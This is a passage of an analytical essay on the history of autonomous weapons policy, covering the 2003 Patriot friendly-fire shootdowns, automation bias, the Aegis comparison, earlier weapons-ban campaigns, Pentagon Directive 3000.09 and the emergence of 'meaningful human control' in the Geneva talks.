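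The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working without direct links to its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

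Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting might therefore have prevented the accident. But the crew could not tell from the screen whether the missile was real, and a crew that waits when it is real may lose its radar and be killed.

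The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He mentioned the transponder, the broad criteria and the rules of engagement, but left out the crew's training and isolation.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

*Machine Failing* recounts that two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Identification had failed on both sides, since the radar had targeted a friendly aircraft and the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's published summary does not explain how the Patriot computer had classified the F-16. Such lock-ons were common enough that pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries. One pilot said afterwards that he was relieved that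 nobody had been hurt and that the army had one less radar to target them with.

The third accident followed from a precaution that commanders took after the Tornado was lost. They had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave the commanders a second look at each target. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was on a bombing run near Karbala in an F/A-18. The Patriot system displayed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because of that setting, the first available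 launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

Hawley believes there was no ballistic missile and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* gives a more specific account, based on work by Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: when Patriot radars close to one another follow the same aircraft, their pulses can create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". A radar works out distance from the time its pulse takes to return, so a neighbour's pulse reflected from the same aircraft may look like an echo from somewhere else. Postol called his explanation "an informed guess".

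The battery had launched a PAC-3 at the ghost track. The PAC-3 is a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by direct impact. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and detected White's aircraft instead.

US Central Command gave a simpler account, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley's earlier account was similar. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, says the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself. Whether the system misread a real aircraft or tracked a ghost matters for prevention. If it misread a real aircraft, a better IFF system might have corrected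 the error. If the track was a ghost, there was nothing at that position to answer a query, and the crew could have identified every aircraft in the area correctly and still fired. The agreement of the three command posts is also weaker evidence for the official account than it seems, because radars that interfere with one another may all produce the same false track.

An army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the soldiers had done what the army trained them to do.

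### Two errors in eleven engagements

Sources disagree about how often the system erred. Hawley's 2007 study counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts 12, of which three, or 25 per cent, were friendly fire. The larger count includes the F-16 incident, in which only the aircraft fired. Patriot units therefore fired on friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

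That rate leaves out the decisions to hold fire. Central Command told Arms Control Today that Patriot units let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where the system predicted they would land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The rate also doesn't measure the danger to each flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

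The Defense Science Board explained that the number of flights made accidents likely even with a good system. About 60 Patriot batteries were watching the sky, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a battery made a fatal mistake once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average. Friendly aircraft also flew more than 4,000 sorties for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. A computer set up to miss no missile will sometimes raise a false alarm, and when aircraft so outnumber missiles, even rare false alarms can make up a large share of the targets.

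### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, as it had stopped eight of the nine it engaged and probably the ninth. But the board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It also found that the army, navy and air force shared far less radar data than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". It criticised Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic and relied on operators who had learned to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but it wanted operators to have more control in Iraq, where there were few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft.

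The army had also known about the computer's weakness. Hawley's 2007 study reports that several operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem when they updated the software, and trainers did not teach crews about it. The study quotes classified army inquiries that criticised a "blind faith in technology" and training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. One inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

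In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the answer, placed most of the blame on decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without finding out whether people could do it.

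His best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator can improve on the computer's recommendation only if he has other information about the track or knows when the computer tends to be wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either. Such an operator will approve nearly everything the computer recommends, so the battery hits much the same targets as it would if nobody had to approve them. Kahn and colleagues point out that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that a person had confirmed the wrong target. The requirement for human authorisation did not prevent this automation bias.

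In the Tornado case, "inadequately trained" refers to what the Patriot crew had been taught. The British board described the crew as fully trained, but their courses had taught them to recognise generic threats and had neglected false alarms and the particular threats from Iraq. Hawley wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean for this work, because people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

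Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the accidents seemed to prove him right. A senior warrant officer on the army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But two shootdowns cannot show how much better an expert crew would have done. *Machine Failing* blames the way the army acquired its software, which implies that even experts would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado suggests otherwise, at least in that case.

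### The army and the navy compared

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the system on the Vincennes, to find out how much depends on the organisation that uses a weapon. The two systems can do similar things. Like Patriot, Aegis has a setting in which the computer picks out threats for people to engage, and another in which it fires at anything that meets set limits unless a sailor halts it. The army and the navy nevertheless ran them differently:

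| | Patriot in the army | Aegis in the navy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement as the default | Preference for decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a track | Crews relied heavily on the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors take part and can do it by hand |
| Training | Drills, speed and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF can fail |
| Accident | Operators accepted a wrong classification in 2003 | The crew misreported correct data in 1988 |

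They conclude that rules, training and staffing can build automation bias into an organisation or reduce it, and that neither the Patriot nor the Aegis approach prevents every accident. This is a problem for regulating weapons by their technical features alone, because such a rule would treat Patriot and Aegis much alike, although the people in charge of them had quite different roles.

The comparison shows this difference better than it explains the accidents. The navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. They also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to the navy's investigation, Aegis had only matched it to a transponder code that military aircraft could also use. A crew that is sceptical of its equipment is also not necessarily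 slower to fire. The same manual includes the instruction that if time was short and sailors could not get a correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this instruction could also have shot down the Tornado.

On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published the comparison, the navy had its own friendly-fire accident when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both airmen ejected safely.

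### What changed afterwards

The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles, so the restriction was never tested. The air force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

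Keeping launchers on standby had been a clumsy way to prevent automatic fire, so the army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the battery cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. The army also added checks to the chain of command and taught crews how to question the computer's classification.

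Training changed less. Instructors began to include situations like those of 2003, but courses did not become much longer, and the army kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley's team demonstrated a new training method based on hard, unfamiliar cases. Units were able to get the additional equipment, but the army did little to adopt the method, which the team considered more important. In later tests, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

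The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that aircrew check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off and that a cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The ones it published covered equipment, airspace and cooperation with the Americans, and did not include a limit on automatic fire.

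Weapon Safe goes further than anything the navy's investigators proposed after the Vincennes, because it can stop a weapon from attacking without a person's consent. But the army adopted it to protect friendly aircraft, and it is a setting crews can use rather than a ban on automatic fire. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both thought a large missile attack would still call for a high level of automation. In their published findings, neither the Board nor the British inquiry considered whether it is acceptable in principle for a machine to start an attack. The accidents changed how the army used Patriot, but that is only weak evidence of a change in norms.

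Hawley writes that American air defence systems had already operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to the policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012. However, the law he cites concerns defences against strategic missiles early in their flight, so it is doubtful whether it applied to Patriot. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how anyone designed or ran these systems, because nobody had clearly defined it. Developers and commanders considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

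## How campaigners and the Pentagon used earlier bans and accidents, 1995 to 2013

The demand for a general limit on what a weapon may do without a person came from scholars and humanitarian organisations, not from the inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. They modelled their campaign on treaties about other weapons: a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaigns against lasers and landmines with the one against autonomous weapons, and argued that the newer campaign had copied the earlier ones too closely. Both want a binding rule themselves, and Sauer belongs to one of the groups that founded the campaign.

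### Blinding lasers

From the mid-1960s, armed forces in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers, using them to measure distances and mark targets for guided weapons, among other things. But a laser that destroys a tank's optical sensors can also blind its crew. When governments first discussed this problem in the 1970s, they treated blinding lasers as a future weapon, and the problem seemed much less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage.

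Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the Red Cross followed in 1989. The Red Cross set out to persuade governments with expertise rather than shame them in public, and held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. The weapon was unfamiliar, but everyone could imagine going blind. Supporters of a ban had to answer the argument that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing him. They replied that the injury is sudden and permanent, that no prosthesis can relieve it, and that people get 80 to 90 per cent of their sensory stimulation through their eyes.

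The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then adopted a national policy of not using them and became a leading supporter of the ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device a soldier used. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the Americans secured this narrower ban in a closed meeting. The protocol therefore covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

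Rosert and Sauer call the protocol a preventive ban and the only outright weapons ban that states have negotiated within the CCW. They also mention that some versions of the weapon had already appeared on the battlefield, so it would be more accurate to say that states banned a rare weapon before it became common. It was still an encouraging precedent for later campaigners, because governments had acted on predicted injuries instead of waiting for thousands of victims.

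### Landmines and cluster munitions

When the campaign against landmines began, they were already in use all over the world, and armies considered them lawful, effective and indispensable for defence. Campaigners therefore had to change the reputation of a weapon that soldiers knew well, mainly by showing what it did to people. The Red Cross, Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch published figures from field hospitals showing that the problem was much larger than anyone had known. Photographs of people who had lost limbs showed the injuries behind these figures. Other studies disputed the military case for mines, finding that they had a negligible effect on the outcome of conflicts.

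Rosert and Sauer cite research that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims of landmines, despite data to the contrary. This mattered because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks that do not distinguish between civilians and fighters, so a weapon that mostly maims civilians is easier to condemn than one that mostly maims soldiers.

Human Rights Watch helped launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand organisations eventually joined. At the CCW review conference of 1995 and 1996, the campaign published lists of governments for and against a ban. The conference agreed only on restrictions, which treated "smart" mines more leniently than "dumb" ones. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the United Nations. Only governments that supported the aim of a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds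 majority. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. The states finished the treaty in fourteen months and signed it in December 1997.

Opponents of cluster munitions followed the same route. They called the weapons "de facto landmines" to link them to the existing ban on landmines. At the 2006 CCW review conference, only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions. Norway nevertheless invited governments to Oslo to negotiate a ban, though some supporters feared that too few would come. Several European middle powers joined, other states followed, and the treaty was ready in 2008.

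Both campaigns left the CCW after a single failed attempt, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles spanning ten years. Outside the CCW, a group of willing states can write a stronger rule because unwilling states cannot block it, but the treaty will not bind those unwilling states, which are often the ones that make and use the weapon.

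### Why autonomous weapons fit these models badly

The table compares the two successful campaigns that Rosert and Sauer studied with the case of autonomous weapons as it stood in 2020.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the ban | Lasers designed to blind | A recognisable kind of mine | A function that almost any weapon can have |
| Harm that campaigners could show | Expected blindness | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital data | No typical injury, no images of victims and no data |
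| Main legal objection | Unnecessary suffering of soldiers | Failure to distinguish civilians | Loss of human control, which is not yet a legal rule of its own |
| Military value | Low for blinding, high for other uses of lasers | Seemed high until campaigners disputed it | Seemed very high |
| Forum | CCW | Outside the United Nations | CCW, without a binding rule |

Autonomy is hard to regulate because it is something a weapon does, often only some of the time. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, contrasts this with older arms control. The treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe relied on defining and counting equipment, which inspectors could do with tanks. An inspector looking at a drone, however, could not tell whether it needs an operator's consent for each attack or attacks whatever matches its stored criteria, and a software update could change it from one to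 the other. The Patriot battery already posed this problem, since its crew could switch it between semi-automatic and automatic mode.

Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive wounds. Doctors can recognise landmine wounds, but a missile causes the same wounds whether a person or a program selected the target. Even with a complete record of a war's casualties, a campaigner could not tell which ones resulted from autonomous targeting without knowing how each weapon had been set.

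The legal argument is also weaker. In 2012 and 2013 campaigners stressed that machines would be unable to tell civilians from fighters, much as earlier campaigners had said of mines. Mines will never be able to do this, but computers might, and then the argument would no longer hold. Rosert and Sauer point out that even opponents of autonomous weapons accept that some uses could be lawful. Such weapons do violate the proposed standard of meaningful human control, but states have not made that standard binding.

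Finally, governments would give up more by banning autonomous weapons than they did by banning landmines. A weapon that does not wait for an operator can react faster, needs fewer people and can keep working when an enemy jams its communications. Landmine campaigners could cite studies showing that mines rarely changed the course of a conflict. It is much harder to argue that a navy gains little by firing automatically at a missile that will arrive in seconds.

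Rosert and Sauer therefore advised the campaign to stop treating autonomous weapons as a category, to ask states for a positive duty to keep human control, and to rest its case on human dignity. They argued that a machine which decides to kill someone treats that person as an object. They also thought the CCW could vote by majority, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. Better sensors would not weaken the dignity argument, but the argument also makes accidents less relevant. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill even when it hits the right target, a case in which it hit the wrong one adds little.

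Their comparison is limited, as they partly concede, because the campaigns against lasers and landmines both ended in treaties. It cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features as successful ones, and it cannot rank those features. The laser case suggests that campaigners can succeed without documented victims if people can foresee the injury. The lack of a typical injury may therefore hinder opponents of autonomous weapons more than the lack of victims.

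### The founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Interest in the subject grew with the number of robots in war. The American forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 took no ground robots, but by the end of 2008 they had about 12,000, according to *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009). Unlike Aegis or Patriot, most of these machines were steered by remote control. Soldiers often used them to examine or dismantle roadside bombs, and an armed version called SWORDS also needed a human operator to fire. Singer was concerned with where the technology was heading, and compared the situation with the First World War, when armies used aircraft and chemical shells before anyone had agreed on rules for them.

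A few scholars had been warning about military uses of artificial intelligence since the early 2000s. In 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which spent the next few years raising the issue among experts. Rosert and Sauer say the issue's political breakthrough came when Human Rights Watch adopted it. They call both Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross gatekeepers, established organisations whose choice of causes determines which ones governments and other campaigners hear about.

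On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them, and released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations argued that these "future weapons" would lack the human qualities that help to restrain the killing of civilians, and that it would be difficult to hold anyone responsible when a machine killed unlawfully.

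According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 as an international coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch. It demanded a ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, recommended that states adopt national moratoria. In November, 117 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014.

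This history closely fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norm entrepreneurs. People with strong views found an organisation to work from, and some had learned how to campaign in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. They also found a memorable name, "killer robots". It attracted journalists, but they illustrated their articles with pictures of the Terminator, and opponents could use the name to dismiss the discussion as science fiction. Blinding lasers had also had a reputation as science fiction in the 1970s.

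Rosert and Sauer trace the campaign's origins to academic warnings, the scholars' committee and the decision by Human Rights Watch, not to any accident. They never mention the Vincennes or the Patriot shootdowns, which would be surprising if those accidents had launched the campaign or given it its best evidence. The omission is weaker evidence about what individual campaigners had in mind, because Rosert and Sauer were comparing strategies rather than collecting examples.

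### The Vincennes as an argument against a ban

Opponents of a ban soon cited the Vincennes too. The international lawyer Schmitt (2013) replied to *Losing Humanity* that February with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which called a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". His main legal point was that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could ever use it lawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire at cities, but Iraq could lawfully fire them at troops in an empty desert. In the same way, Schmitt argued, an army could lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians to attack a column of tanks in an area with no civilians.

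He then questioned whether a person in the loop makes attacks safer, and gave two examples. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s flew close past two American helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988, by his account, the computers of the Vincennes "accurately indicated that the aircraft was ascending", but through human error the crew believed it was descending to attack, and fired to defend the ship.

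Schmitt is right on the central fact, that the crew reported a descent while the recordings show a climb. But his summary makes Aegis look more helpful than it was according to the 1988 record. The displays did not indicate that the aircraft was ascending, so sailors had to work out the trend from successive readings. Schmitt's account might suggest that the crew ignored a clear signal, but the climb became clear only when investigators laid out the data afterwards.

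His account also attributes the attack to the false report that the aircraft was descending, a point on which Admirals Fogarty and Crowe disagreed. The computer could not have corrected the crew's "F-14" label, because it had no means of recognising an airliner. The case therefore supports Schmitt's claim that having a person in the loop does not solve every problem, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that a machine would have done better.

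Schmitt describes Aegis and Patriot as "human-supervised" autonomous weapons, but on the day of the Vincennes shootdown Aegis could not fire until the captain turned a key. The Vincennes is thus a case of a person misusing good data from a system that was not acting autonomously. Comparing it only with the helicopters would suggest that people are the weak point. The Patriot cases might support the opposite conclusion. When a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the computer had misclassified the aircraft and the crew believed it.

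Schmitt's own legal test also makes the Vincennes case less reassuring than he suggests. He accepts that a weapon may be lawful in itself but unlawful to use in some places. In his example, a warship on the high seas, far from shipping routes, could use a system that cannot tell civilian objects from military ones. The Vincennes was fighting beneath a busy air corridor, a few minutes' flying time from an airport that airliners shared with fighters. By his reasoning, a commander there would have needed some other way to keep an automatic system of that kind from attacking airliners.

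### Whether the lack of victims led campaigners to older accidents

Campaigners may have cited Iran Air Flight 655 because they had no victims of autonomous weapons to point to. The shootdown killed 290 identifiable people and involved a warship with a well-known computer system. No campaigner's statement from these years shows that this was the reason, however, and there are grounds for doubting that it fully explains the choice.

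One explanation is that the accident was awkward for campaigners, who wanted a ban on weapons that did not yet exist. If they had treated Aegis and Patriot as the same kind of weapon, they would have had to explain whether the ban covered air defences that many navies and armies already relied on. According to Schmitt, *Losing Humanity* did not examine what it called "automatic weapons defense systems", and he gave the Phalanx gun as an example. Leaving such weapons out made the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it also meant that accidents with air defence systems could serve only as analogies.

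Schmitt objected that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board", yet he counted Aegis and Patriot as autonomous weapons under human supervision. Sauer instead defines autonomy by the functions a weapon performs without a person. By that definition, autonomy in weapons already exists, since the Phalanx and the Patriot can fire without human input, as can the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then attacks it. Older accidents are then direct evidence about autonomy, at least where the weapon was set to fire without human input. These would include the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 by a Patriot battery set to fire automatically, but not the shootdown of Flight 655.

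Another reason for doubt is that opponents of a ban also cited the Vincennes, although their argument didn't depend on finding victims. Schmitt wanted an example of human error in a computerised control room. Both sides may have chosen the Vincennes because few other cases were as well known or had such a full public record. The lack of victims of autonomous weapons could still have made the case more attractive to campaigners, but showing this would take letters, minutes or interviews in which they discussed their choice of examples.

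### Directive 3000.09

In 2012 the Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09, its own policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive applies only to the American armed forces. It defines autonomous weapons broadly, expressly including weapons that a person supervises and can override.

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. If it did, no weapon that the directive defines as autonomous could comply. A commander may instead exercise judgement earlier, for instance by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against which kinds of target. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the phrase sets no minimum. Bode and Huelss cite the criticism that the requirement will be "ineffective and irrelevant"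 once faster technology and the demands of combat leave people less involved in the decision.

Schmitt also quotes several more concrete provisions that apply to the heads of the army, navy and air force departments, the commander of special operations forces and other senior officials. These officials must ensure that trained operators can readily understand the controls, that a weapon gives feedback on its status, and that there are clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. They must certify that operators have learned what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. They must also periodically review training, tactics and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy "in realistic operational conditions", including what an enemy might do to it.

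The directive's requirements cover problems that appeared in the earlier accidents, including the altitude display on the Vincennes, the rote drills of the Patriot crews, and the order to ready launchers that were in automatic mode. Some of these mistakes would have been less likely if the army and navy had met those requirements at the time.

It is plausible that the accidents shaped the directive, since American officials wrote it within ten years of the Patriot shootdowns, but that resemblance does not prove it. The provisions that Schmitt quotes mention no particular incident, and an engineer could have recommended clear displays and realistic training after reading about aircraft cockpits or nuclear power stations. One would need drafts, or testimony from the officials, to show that they had the Vincennes or the Patriot in mind.

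The directive also requires weapons to have safeguards, protection against tampering and a suitable interface for their operators, in proportion to the harm that an "unintended engagement" or a loss of control to unauthorised people could cause. Schmitt discusses this passage in connection with hackers, who might turn a weapon against its owners or against civilians. The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 were also unintended engagements in the ordinary sense, because nobody wanted to hit an airliner or an allied aircraft. Locks and tamper-proof software would not have prevented them, because each system was operated by its own authorised crew. In two of the three cases, the crew deliberately fired at what they took to be an enemy.

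Rosert and Sauer report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross later adopted the Pentagon's idea of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. This moved the discussion away from thinking machines with free will and towards the tasks that people hand over to machines. Campaigners and the Pentagon thus came to describe the problem in the same way, though they disagreed about what to do. A shared vocabulary can help a norm form, but a norm also requires a judgement about which conduct is acceptable.

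### The claim that the directive was a moratorium

Human Rights Watch called the directive "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", citing its limits on the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons and a clause under which it would expire after ten years.

Bode and Huelss agree with Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, that the Pentagon's directive was misread as a ten-year pause. A Pentagon spokesperson had explained that a ten-year expiry date was routine for such directives. The directive also contained procedures for waiving its restrictions, and it allowed "semi-autonomous" weapons to use lethal force provided a human operator had selected the individual targets or specific groups of targets.

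The last exception could be wide. An operator might designate a group of vehicles, and a missile might then search for them, choose one and strike it. Whether that weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what it means to have "selected" a target, which Bode and Huelss complain the directive hardly defines. Critics have called the line between the two categories a distinction without a difference. That is a fair objection for weapons that search a large area for anything of a given type, but it goes too far for the simplest cases, such as a missile that a pilot locks onto one particular aircraft.

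According to Schmitt, the United States had no fully autonomous weapons in service at the time and no plans to develop lethal ones, apart from supervised systems for the local defence of vehicles and installations with people in them. This supports the moratorium reading. But a lack of plans was not a promise to do without such weapons, and Schmitt agreed with Human Rights Watch that the policy could change as the technology improved. The armed forces also went on using Aegis and Patriot, which could select and engage targets by themselves.

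Later events also fit the view that the directive was an ordinary policy document. The Pentagon amended it in 2017 and revised it in 2023, after the original ten years had passed. These changes alone do not refute Human Rights Watch, because a government can also amend and extend a moratorium. The waivers are the stronger objection, because a rule under which officials can obtain permission is a set of conditions rather than a moratorium. Bode and Huelss also quote the view that the directive signalled to manufacturers that the Pentagon was "serious" about autonomous weapons.

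The earlier campaigns help explain why Directive 3000.09 was called a moratorium. The United States had stopped exporting landmines before the 1997 treaty, and its decision not to use blinding lasers had helped open the way to the 1995 protocol. If the directive was a moratorium, campaigners could present it as a similar first step and ask other governments to follow. But the laser policy had committed the United States not to use a weapon, whereas the directive set the conditions under which it could build and use one.

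## The Geneva talks and the idea of human control, 2014 to 2019

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than five years before they adopted eleven guiding principles in November 2019. Over that time the discussion moved from the machines to the people who use them, largely because of the phrase "meaningful human control", which a small British organisation had introduced in 2013. Many governments liked the phrase, but they disagreed about what it required, and it does not appear in the principles.

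### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 is a British organisation that campaigns for stricter weapons laws. It called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, eight months before Human Rights Watch did, and later helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports back, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system correctly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict.

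Article 36 replied that these principles are not problems a computer can solve. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula defines what is excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 also pointed out that a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. A promise of "human control" without further detail would therefore rule out nothing.

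Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and listed three minimum requirements. The people responsible for an attack need enough information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why a system has suggested a particular target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 considered that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration.

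Article 36 based its argument on the law and British policy. It did not mention the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns or any other accident, and its argument would apply even to a weapon that never malfunctioned.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate, and give several reasons why the idea succeeded. People without technical knowledge could understand it, and it was vague enough for governments with different views to accept. It also let diplomats set aside their dispute over what "autonomous" means. The British definition covered almost no existing weapon, while the American one covered many.

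Campaigners soon built the phrase "meaningful human control" into their own demand. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the Geneva delegates, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without such control. But the phrase had already begun to lose its precision. In 2014 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, UNIDIR explained in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, the phrase could mean control over the whole weapon, over its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack.

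### From informal meetings to an expert group

The members of the CCW held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, called it the first multilateral meeting on the subject. She worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the campaign. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016.

By the third meeting, some participants wanted to talk less about technology. The *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, supported an "emerging view" that diplomats should also consider the human role. CNAS argued that it made little sense to base a weapons ban on what machines could not yet do, since machines might improve.

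At the end of 2016 governments set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. States still disagreed about definitions. At the November 2017 session most wanted at least a working definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, a disarmament group's newsletter on the talks. The group met twice in 2018, and Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) reported an emerging consensus that further talks should focus on the form of human control. In March 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), the experts compared four possible results: a binding treaty, a political declaration, a set of guidelines or principles, and better use of existing law.

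### Three versions of human control

Article 36's version of meaningful human control applies to each attack. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". A Patriot battery operator who authorised whatever the screen recommended would therefore not have had meaningful control, even though the missile could not launch without his approval.

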